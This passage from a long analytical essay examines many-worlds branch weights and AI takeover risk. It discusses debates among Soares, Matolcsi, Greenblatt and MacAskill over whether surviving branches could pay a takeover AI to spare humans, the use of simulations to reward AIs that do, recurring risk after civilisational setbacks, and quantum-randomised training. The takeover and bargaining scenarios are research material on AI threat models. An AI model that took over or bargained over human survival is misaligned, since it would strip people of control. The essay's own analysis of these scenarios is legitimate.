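Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put numbers on this in the same comments. Suppose that Soares is 35, and that the probability of an AI takeover would be 10⁻¹⁰ higher if he had never existed. Greenblatt thought a much smaller effect would be surprising, and that if it were much smaller, it might make sense for Soares to do something else. One bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago decided whether Soares would exist, and one bit could equally have produced someone as useful. So one random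 bit can lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, which is nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵, and 75 bits can presumably lower it by at least as much.

For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined using about ten bits to change the weather or which children are born, so that Soares avoids an illness and works one more week. If 10⁻¹⁰ is spread evenly over a 20-year career, one week's share is 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ (52 × 20), or about 10⁻¹³.

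One bit may be too few to produce a particular person, since only one of tens of millions of sperm fertilizes the egg. But this hardly affects the argument, because even if only one branch in 30 million contained such a researcher, the contribution to survival would still be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, more than 100,000 times 2⁻⁷⁵.

The weak step is the 10⁻¹⁰ itself. It is an average over everything the person making the estimate is unsure of, including how hard alignment is. Here is one set of beliefs that fits it:

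| How things stand | Credence | Weight of survival | How much the researcher lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 0.795 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Almost nothing |
| In the balance | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Safe | 0.195 | Nearly 1 | Almost nothing |
| Average | | 0.2 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The researcher lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ on average, as Greenblatt supposed, but only because of the 1% credence that things are in the balance. If the world is doomed, survival has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The argument therefore sets a lower limit on the average weight of survival, but not on its weight in a doomed world. The limit on the average is of little use, because anyone with a 20% credence in survival already accepts an average of 0.2. Greenblatt saw the difficulty and called his argument "a bit messy". How much Soares would help depends on logical facts, and Greenblatt had averaged over those facts when the question was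 about the effect across branches.

This may explain why the two sides found each other's position so puzzling. Soares had guessed that, if people die, survival has a weight far below 2⁻⁷⁵. On the beliefs in the table, a catastrophe would make it 99.4% likely that the world had been doomed from the start, so the most likely weight of survival would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the average would be about 0.3%, because of the remaining 0.6% probability that the outcome had been in the balance and humanity was unlucky. Soares's guess is reasonable if he meant the most likely value, but it would be far too low as an average. Another commenter under Matolcsi's post suspected that people in the thread were confusing the actual ratio between branches with their uncertainty about that ratio. Matolcsi replied to a similar point that he had understood the distinction all along.

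To extend the argument to doomed worlds, someone would have to show that a researcher can still make that much difference when alignment is as hard as Soares fears. The Taiwan example comes closer to covering those worlds, because a chip shortage slows AI development however hard alignment is. But we can only guess what people would do with the extra time, and if they would waste it in almost every branch, the branches where humanity survives could still have a tiny total weight.

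### How the share depends on the starting date

Soares agreed that random events have more influence the earlier they happen. Fifty years ago, 75 random bits could have changed who was born, and he thought they would very likely have been enough to save a doomed world. He thought 75 bits were much less likely to be enough if they came within the last few years. Once people can hear self-replicating factories approaching, he thought survival had almost no weight. He didn't know when the point of no return comes, but guessed that it was weeks, months or years before the end, not decades.

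The physics of small differences supports part of the case that the outcome is already settled, since children conceived after a split today will be too young to affect AI by 2036.

Matolcsi saw no sharp distinction between years and decades. He asked whether he should seek promises of payment only from people over 40 if survival had a weight of one in a million 40 years ago and has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ now. Those two weights are compatible. Suppose that by 2024, survival had a weight of one in a thousand in a thousandth of the branches from 1984, and 2⁻⁷⁵ in the rest. Measured from 1984, its weight would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, but someone in 2024 would most likely be in a branch where it was 2⁻⁷⁵.

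In his post, he had questioned whether the present was the right starting date. An AI deciding whether to spare people needs to believe only that some civilisation like ours succeeded and would reward it for doing so, so he thought the branches could just as well start 200 years ago. Soares answered that earlier splits leave more survivors, but these survivors would have less reason to care about us in particular and many more lost populations to rescue. People can also be very strict about who counts as themselves. Soares recalled a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would eat it.

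### Acting when the outcome is determined

Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all if he thought the outcome was so nearly fixed. Soares asked in return whether someone in a fully deterministic universe should give up on it just because its fate was determined, when they didn't know whether it would live or die. People still don't know how far the public will respond to argument, or how sensibly governments will react if it does. Facts like these may already determine the outcome. Soares wouldn't be shocked to learn that a few chance illnesses and a well-timed storm would not have been enough to change it.

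Soares's answer is sound, because an outcome can be insensitive to random events and still depend on what people decide. Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and competent engineers who have seen the forecast will open a spillway. The town survives in nearly every branch, but only because the engineers act. If they went home because they thought its survival was overdetermined, the town would flood. Similarly, humanity may be safe in nearly every branch because people in nearly every branch do the necessary work.

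Effort matters much less if the world is doomed. If survival has a weight of only 2⁻⁷⁵ even with everyone's efforts included, those efforts added at most 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares didn't dispute this. He said the worlds where survival depends on his choices "are the ones that render my choices meaningful", whether or not those worlds are deterministic. Someone with the beliefs in the table could work on AI safety because of the 1% chance that the outcome isn't settled, and still think the world is most likely doomed.

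A choice can also settle the outcome without anyone knowing which way. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* describes someone who gives equal credence to two theories about speeding up AI research in the United States. On one theory, the probability of catastrophe is 98% with the extra research and zero without it. The other theory reverses these figures. Suppose the 98% is a branch weight. If every branch follows the same decision, the share of branches with a catastrophe is either 0.98 or 0, depending on which theory is correct. If a quantum coin decides, half the branches by weight do the research, and the share is 0.49 whichever theory is correct. The person's credence in catastrophe is 0.49 under either way of deciding. A tiny random event that changes nobody's policy would leave the share close to 0.98 or 0.

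Another commenter defended working on alignment even if one person's life's work can't make a difference, because many people's work might, as with voting. This argument is easier to accept under decision theories that treat your choice as also the choice of everyone who reasons as you do. Soares has defended ideas of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found it strange that someone could control what an exact copy light-years away writes on a whiteboard by choosing what to write on their own. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares attributes much of this sense of strangeness to framing the situation badly.

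But Soares thought Matolcsi took the idea too far. Matolcsi had argued that if people today resolve to pay for others, their resolve is linked to the survivors' decision to pay, so it helps save them. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and claims some of the credit for being willing to do the same if big and strong enough. Matolcsi answered that the comparison is fair for survivors whose history split from ours long ago, but not for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions would be much more like ours.

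### What each side conceded

Matolcsi said that the exact weight wasn't very important to him. Soares could say one in a billion, and AI safety would still be worth working on, but it would be hard to compensate an AI for a year's delay. Greenblatt likewise said that one in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective", and that he was very unsure how much a single quantum bit changes. So even if their arguments refute the 2⁻⁷⁵ estimate, they don't show that survivors would have enough resources to rescue anyone.

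Soares agreed that survival has more weight than 2⁻⁷⁵, measured from now, in at least some of the worlds he found plausible. But his best guess was that if Earth is utterly doomed, more than 75 quantum events would have to change to save it. He said he hadn't thought about this in detail and was open to argument.

He conceded more on another objection to the trade. He had argued that distant survivors couldn't tell which civilisations had really died, and would waste nearly all their payments on imaginary ones. If the survivors had a weight of one in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰, and each of 50 remaining bits of uncertainty halved the value of their payments, the result would be 2⁻⁸⁰, again too little to buy a star.

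Matolcsi then proposed a bet, with a panel of judges to decide who was right. While they were working out the terms, Soares decided that this objection was wrong. The survivors could run simulations of worlds where an AI takes over, and reward the AIs that spare people. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people, even if the survivors had never identified its own world. But he didn't withdraw his earlier doubt that surviving branches of humanity would have much to offer, since he expected failure to be correlated across branches.

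Matolcsi also said he would now describe the plan as insurance among young civilisations that don't yet know their chances, in which those that succeed help those that fail. Aliens could then be among those helping, so the plan would depend less on how many branches descending from our present contain survivors.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt put the chance at perhaps 85% that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive could come from the AI's own preferences, trade with aliens, or payments from humans in other branches. He thought it plausible that nearly all potential payers would rather spend their resources on something else, but that a tiny fraction of them might be enough. One reader saw about a 1% chance that payments from other branches would give an AI such a motive. The reader expected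 that if AI does kill everyone, the outcome would be "fairly overdetermined", so humans would survive in too few branches to have much to bargain with.

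## Decisions that depend on which reading is used

Soares and Matolcsi argued about the weight of surviving branches because it limits what survivors could give an AI in another branch. For most decisions, as with a single bet, the weight matters only because it affects a person's credence. Suppose two directors of a company must decide whether to release an AI system, and both have a credence of 0.1 that it would cause a catastrophe. They should make the same decision even if one is certain that catastrophe would have a tenth of the branch weight, while the other is 10% sure that it would have all the weight and 90% sure that it would have none.

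If the company can run tests before release, the directors can reasonably disagree about whether testing is worthwhile. Suppose release does 1 unit of good if all goes well and 20 units of harm if it causes a catastrophe. An immediate release is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so both directors would reject it. The second director thinks the system is already either safe or deadly, so a perfect test would let the company release it only if it is safe. That has a 90% chance, so the option is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first director thinks the outcome depends on quantum events that haven't happened yet, so no test could help.

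### Facing the risk twice

In December 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill published an essay about humanity having to develop advanced AI more than once. Humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and then suffer a "catastrophic setback" that pushes technology back by at least a century. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could do this without killing everyone. Civilisation would very probably recover, but it would then have to develop advanced AI again, perhaps without today's knowledge of alignment. That knowledge could be lost because solid-state drives can start losing data after a few years without power, and much of what alignment researchers know has never been written down.

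Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe in each run and q the probability of a setback after surviving the first. The possibility of a second run then adds

(1 − p) × q × p

to the total risk. If p and q are both 10%, the added risk is 0.9 percentage points. If every later run could also end in a setback, the total risk would be p/(1 − (1 − p)q), which is about 18% for p = 0.1 and q = 0.5.

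The choice of reading can greatly change the importance of other dangers. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. MacAskill's essay supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after superintelligence, and a 10% risk in the second run. Multiplying these adds about 0.5%, which makes the total risk from nuclear war about six times the direct risk.

One commenter objected that the calculation treats all risk as chance. A fair coin that lands heads can still land tails on the next toss. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails and you don't know which, one toss of heads shows that every later toss will be heads too. Alignment might be like the second coin. For example, it might be solvable by brute force with enough data, in which case a civilisation that succeeds once will succeed again. The commenter concluded that "merely uncertain" risks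 don't recur. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that most cases lie in between, because people are unsure which of several probabilities is the real one.

The variance of the share covers all these cases. Suppose the share s is the same in both runs, the runs are independent once s is given, and the probability of a setback doesn't depend on s. For a given s, the second run adds q × s(1 − s). Averaging over the possible shares, and using E[s²] = c² + Var(s), gives

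added risk = q × (E[s] − E[s²]) = q[c(1 − c) − Var(s)].

With c = q = 0.1, three sets of beliefs give these results:

| Belief about the share | Var(s) | Added risk | Risk in a second run, for those who survive the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 0.1 | 0 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 20% sure that it is 0.5; otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 10% sure that it is 1; otherwise 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

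All three people give the first run a 10% risk. The differences arise because surviving it is evidence that s is low, and stronger evidence for people who were less sure of s. If the share is unchanged, MacAskill's formula therefore gives the largest added risk compatible with a given c and q.

The share might not stay the same, however. Today's outcome could already be settled by the training method that the leading companies use, and a civilisation rebuilding centuries later might use a different one. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares in the two runs and c₁ and c₂ are their averages, the added risk is

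q[(1 − c₁)c₂ − Cov(s₁, s₂)],

where the covariance, Cov(s₁, s₂), measures how far the two shares tend to be high or low together. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the added risk is again 0.9%, even if nothing in either run happens by chance. So an uncertain risk can recur if the fact that settles it changes between the runs. Mathematical facts about alignment would stay the same, whereas facts about particular companies would not. One commenter gave a reason to expect a strong connection between the runs. If the techniques for aligning AI resemble those for making it capable, anyone who rediscovers how to build it will probably rediscover how to align it.

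MacAskill thinks the second run would probably be more dangerous, because he expects present-day society to handle AI unusually well. If the risk is 5% in the first run and 20% in the second, and the chance of a setback is 10%, the added risk is about 1.9%. The objection lowers this figure only to 1.5%. If both outcomes are settled, and whatever would cause a catastrophe in the first run would also cause one in the second, there is still a 15% credence that only the second run is fatal, which makes the added risk 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5%.

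The cause of the setback matters too. One of the essay's examples is an AI takeover attempt that people defeat at enormous cost. Someone with the beliefs in the table's middle row might think this could happen only if the share is 0.5. If it happened, they should put the risk in the second run at 50%.

MacAskill accepted the objection and agreed that the added risk from alignment should be lower than his simple model implied. But he replied that worlds where an AI takeover is very likely or very unlikely whatever anyone does "aren't the interesting worlds, from the perspective of taking action". If people discount preventing setbacks because the outcome may be settled, they should also discount work on alignment today.

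A simple model supports this reply. Suppose a little alignment work reduces the odds of catastrophe by a small fraction δ, whatever those odds are. It then lowers s by about δ × s(1 − s), which averages

δ[c(1 − c) − Var(s)].

The bracketed term is the same as in the formula for added risk. A wider spread of possible shares therefore reduces the value of alignment work and the value of preventing setbacks in the same proportion, and gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It does affect comparisons with other dangers. MacAskill thought the risk from engineered pandemics was more a matter of chance than the risk from AI, which would make work on pandemics relatively more important.

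Another commenter argued that a world where AI takeover is unlikely, whatever people do, is still interesting, because pandemics and wars are the main threats to a good future there. This seems right, so someone deciding whether to work on preventing nuclear war should give extra weight to the possibility that alignment is easy.

MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, has applied similar reasoning to the chance of a very good future, which it calls flourishing. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* explains that a moderate credence in flourishing may combine some credence that it is almost impossible with some that it is very easy, and that extra work achieves little in either case. Its summary estimates that allowing for this makes work on flourishing look about half as promising, and recommends working on problems whose difficulty is better known, other things being equal. The summary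 credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt and the mathematical model to Carlo Leonardo Attubato. This doesn't conflict with the rule for single gambles. The spread of possible shares affects how much an action would change c, but someone who already knows c with and without the action doesn't need to know the spread.

### Spreading outcomes across branches

People who care how catastrophe is distributed among branches may have a reason to make decisions with quantum coins. A 2022 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended this for decisions large enough to affect humanity's survival. Using a quantum coin to choose the colour of your house also creates different branches, but an AI that would kill everyone in one branch would kill everyone in the other too.

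Suppose two strategies for making AI safe each have a 50% chance of working, and each depends on a settled fact unrelated to the other strategy. If a quantum coin picks the strategy, the probability that at least some branches survive rises from 50% to 75%, as in the earlier example with two digits of pi. The probability that at least some branches end in catastrophe rises by the same amount. The expected surviving weight is still 0.5, so people are no safer. One commenter argued that anyone who thinks survival somewhere is good in itself should probably also think extinction somewhere is bad in itself.

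Randomising also lowers the expected surviving weight if one strategy is better. Suppose one has a 60% chance of working and the other has 40%. Compared with everyone following the better strategy, a quantum coin raises the probability that some branches survive from 60% to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%, but lowers the expected surviving weight from 0.6 to 0.5. The 2022 proposal recognised this problem and suggested randomising when the options seem about equally good. One of its examples was a large funder deciding whether to invest in OpenAI.

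Another commenter gave a different reason to want randomness. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress, a 1% chance of making 501 is better than a certainty of making 409. This is a good reason to take risks, but it doesn't depend on many worlds, because the gamble raises the probability of survival from zero to 1% whether it uses quantum randomness or ordinary dice.

A proposal called Everett Insurance is to take the random numbers used in AI training from a quantum device, so that different branches train slightly different models. Training software already uses random numbers, for instance in dropout, which sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Computers correct nearly all physical noise, so the proposal raises the concern that every future branch might otherwise contain the same misaligned system. It gives many worlds only a 5% probability, but argues that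 the change is worth making because it would take a few lines of code and cost about half a cent per request to the device.

Different random numbers don't necessarily produce models that differ in the way that matters. In the fine-tuning experiment, all five seeds made the models more harmful. Everett Insurance notes that the variation would have to be large enough to change a model's behaviour, which could make the model less reliable. One suggested remedy was to have most random numbers produce the usual behaviour and only a small fraction produce larger changes. But if only one number in a thousand produces a different model, at most about a thousandth of the branch weight gets any protection.

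Critics of both proposals replied that some branches will survive anyway. One commenter on the 2022 proposal thought there were so many branches that splitting the world was astronomically unlikely to change whether any survived. The proposal's author answered that such survival might require very strange events, such as AI researchers dying of aneurysms one after another until governments banned the research. The author later added a note accepting the objection and saying they were less excited about the idea. A commenter on Everett Insurance similarly argued that quantum events since the Big Bang have already produced branches in which someone started the training run 0.153 seconds later.

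The objection works against anyone who only wants humanity to survive somewhere, because strange events are enough for that. It doesn't apply to someone who wants survivors to have a substantial weight, such as a tenth, because strange events can't provide that much. That person would prefer randomising only if they valued the first tenth of surviving weight more than the last.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked in 2014 whether people have such a preference. He described a doomsday device that tosses a coin and destroys the Earth if it lands heads, and asked whether people would want it to use a quantum coin or a "logical" coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. He expected most people to choose the quantum coin, which spares half the branches, and he thought this was a real preference, not a bias. He considered destroying the world in every branch "much more than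 twice as bad" as destroying it in half of them.

A commenter explained the preference for the quantum coin as valuing surviving branches out of proportion to their weight. For example, if a surviving weight x has value √x, the quantum coin leaves a weight of 0.5, which is worth about 0.71. The logical coin leaves a weight of 1 or 0 with equal credence, so it is worth 0.5 on average. Someone who values a surviving weight x at x would value both coins at 0.5 and be indifferent between them.

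Under the square root, a quantum device that destroys 70% of the branch weight has a value of √0.3, or about 0.55, which is still better than the logical coin. A person with these values would therefore choose a 70% risk of death for everyone, including themselves, over a 50% risk, to make sure that some branches survive. Anyone who treats branch weights as ordinary probabilities will think this a serious mistake. Someone who treats them as a measure of how much to care about each branch could accept it, but would need a reason to care less about each additional share of survivors.

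The preference for the quantum coin also depends on the starting state. If branches that split from ours centuries ago count too, all the branches descending from today may hold only a tiny part of the total weight. Destroying all of them would hardly change the total, and the square root is almost a straight line over such a small range. The quantum coin's advantage therefore nearly disappears, unless the digit of pi would also doom the older branches. If the difficulty of alignment is a mathematical fact, it might doom them too.

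Another commenter suggested that the preference came from wanting someone to survive. If the device kicked a puppy instead of destroying the world, that commenter wouldn't care which coin it used. The commenter later withdrew the remark, but it fits the idea that people treat losing everyone as a special kind of loss, much as they might want at least one member of their family to survive a disaster.

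### Learning from one's own survival

In the example from *Quantum Immortality*, by Miller and Turchin, you wake up only if you guessed a digit of pi correctly or seven quantum coins all landed heads. If you wake up, how confident should you be that your guess was right?

Ordinary updating uses Bayes' rule. Before you went to sleep, the odds that your guess was right were 1 to 9. You were certain to wake up if it was right but had a 1/128 chance if it was wrong, so waking up multiplies the odds by 128. They become 128 to 9, which is a probability of about 93%.

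The other answer starts from quantum immortality, the idea that a person can always expect to go on experiencing some branch in which they survive. On this view, you were certain to wake up whether your guess was right or wrong, because even if it was wrong, all seven coins landed heads in some branches. Waking up is therefore no evidence about pi, and your credence in the guess should stay at 10%. Most of the remaining 90% should go to the possibility that you survived because of the coins.

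Miller and Turchin explain the disagreement as a choice between counting final states and following paths. Among 1,280 hypothetical sleepers, each guessing a different unknown digit, about 128 guess correctly, and all of them wake up. Of the 1,152 who guess wrongly, about 9 wake up because their coins all land heads. Counting final states gives a survivor a 93% chance of having guessed correctly, since 128 of the 137 survivors did. Following one sleeper's path gives a 10% chance, because each sleeper expects to continue along some path whatever the guess was, and nine in ten guess wrongly.

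Ordinary updating assumes that you might not have woken up, and that branch weight measures how likely you were to wake up. Reasoning from guaranteed survival assumes that you were certain to wake up as long as any surviving branch existed, however small its weight. The many-worlds interpretation implies that the surviving branches exist, but concluding that you were certain to find yourself in one requires a further assumption about personal identity.

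The ordinary answer is more convincing. If the 137 survivors all bet on their guesses at odds based on a 10% credence, they would lose heavily to anyone who used 93%. A friend who was never in danger and finds you alive in the morning should also conclude that you probably guessed right, because you were 128 times more likely to survive if you had. If you kept to 10%, you and your friend would disagree about a digit of pi despite having the same information.

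A commenter on the essay mocked the idea of guaranteed survival by proposing "Quantum Fedoralessness", in which someone who has never been given a fedora could suppose they only ever experience branches where nobody gives them one. Turchin replied that, under the many-worlds interpretation, there is a branch in which a person survives any given risk. But there are also branches without fedoras, so the existence of a branch isn't enough reason to expect to experience it.

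The puzzle in the essay comes from combining the two kinds of reasoning. If you are certain tonight that you will wake up, and you know that waking up will make you 93% sure of your guess, you should apparently be 93% sure already, although you have learned nothing about pi. An ordinary reasoner avoids this because their credence in waking up is only about 0.107, and 0.107 × 0.93 is about 0.1, their original credence in the guess.

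Miller and Turchin consider three responses: giving up on such probabilities, accepting the prediction about pi, or supposing that future survival makes helpful events more likely now. On the third view, a growing risk of war over Taiwan could be a sign that a chip shortage will delay dangerous AI. They take this possibility seriously but admit that they haven't proved it and that it isn't clear how it would work. Someone who rejects guaranteed survival doesn't need any of the three responses.

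The same calculation applies to AI if someone puts a 10% credence on the pessimists being wrong about the danger, and gives humanity a 1/128 chance of surviving by quantum luck if they are right. The best choice of an investment that pays only if humanity survives depends on why it survived. According to Miller and Turchin, if the pessimists were right but humanity was lucky, a company with a large stake in AI, such as Microsoft, would do best. If the pessimists were wrong, a likely reason is that AI turned out to be much less powerful than they expected, which would favour other investments. Given survival, an ordinary reasoner should have a credence of about 93% that the pessimists were wrong, and plan mainly for that case. Someone who reasons from guaranteed survival would keep that credence at 10% and invest heavily in AI.

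The two kinds of reasoning also give different estimates of the risk in a second run of history. Someone with the beliefs in the middle row of the earlier table starts with 20% credence that the share is 0.5 and 80% that it is 0. If civilisation survives advanced AI, suffers a setback and has to develop it again, ordinary updating lowers their estimate of the risk from 10% to 5.6%. Reasoning from guaranteed survival leaves it at 10%, because some branches survive whether the share is 0.5 or 0.
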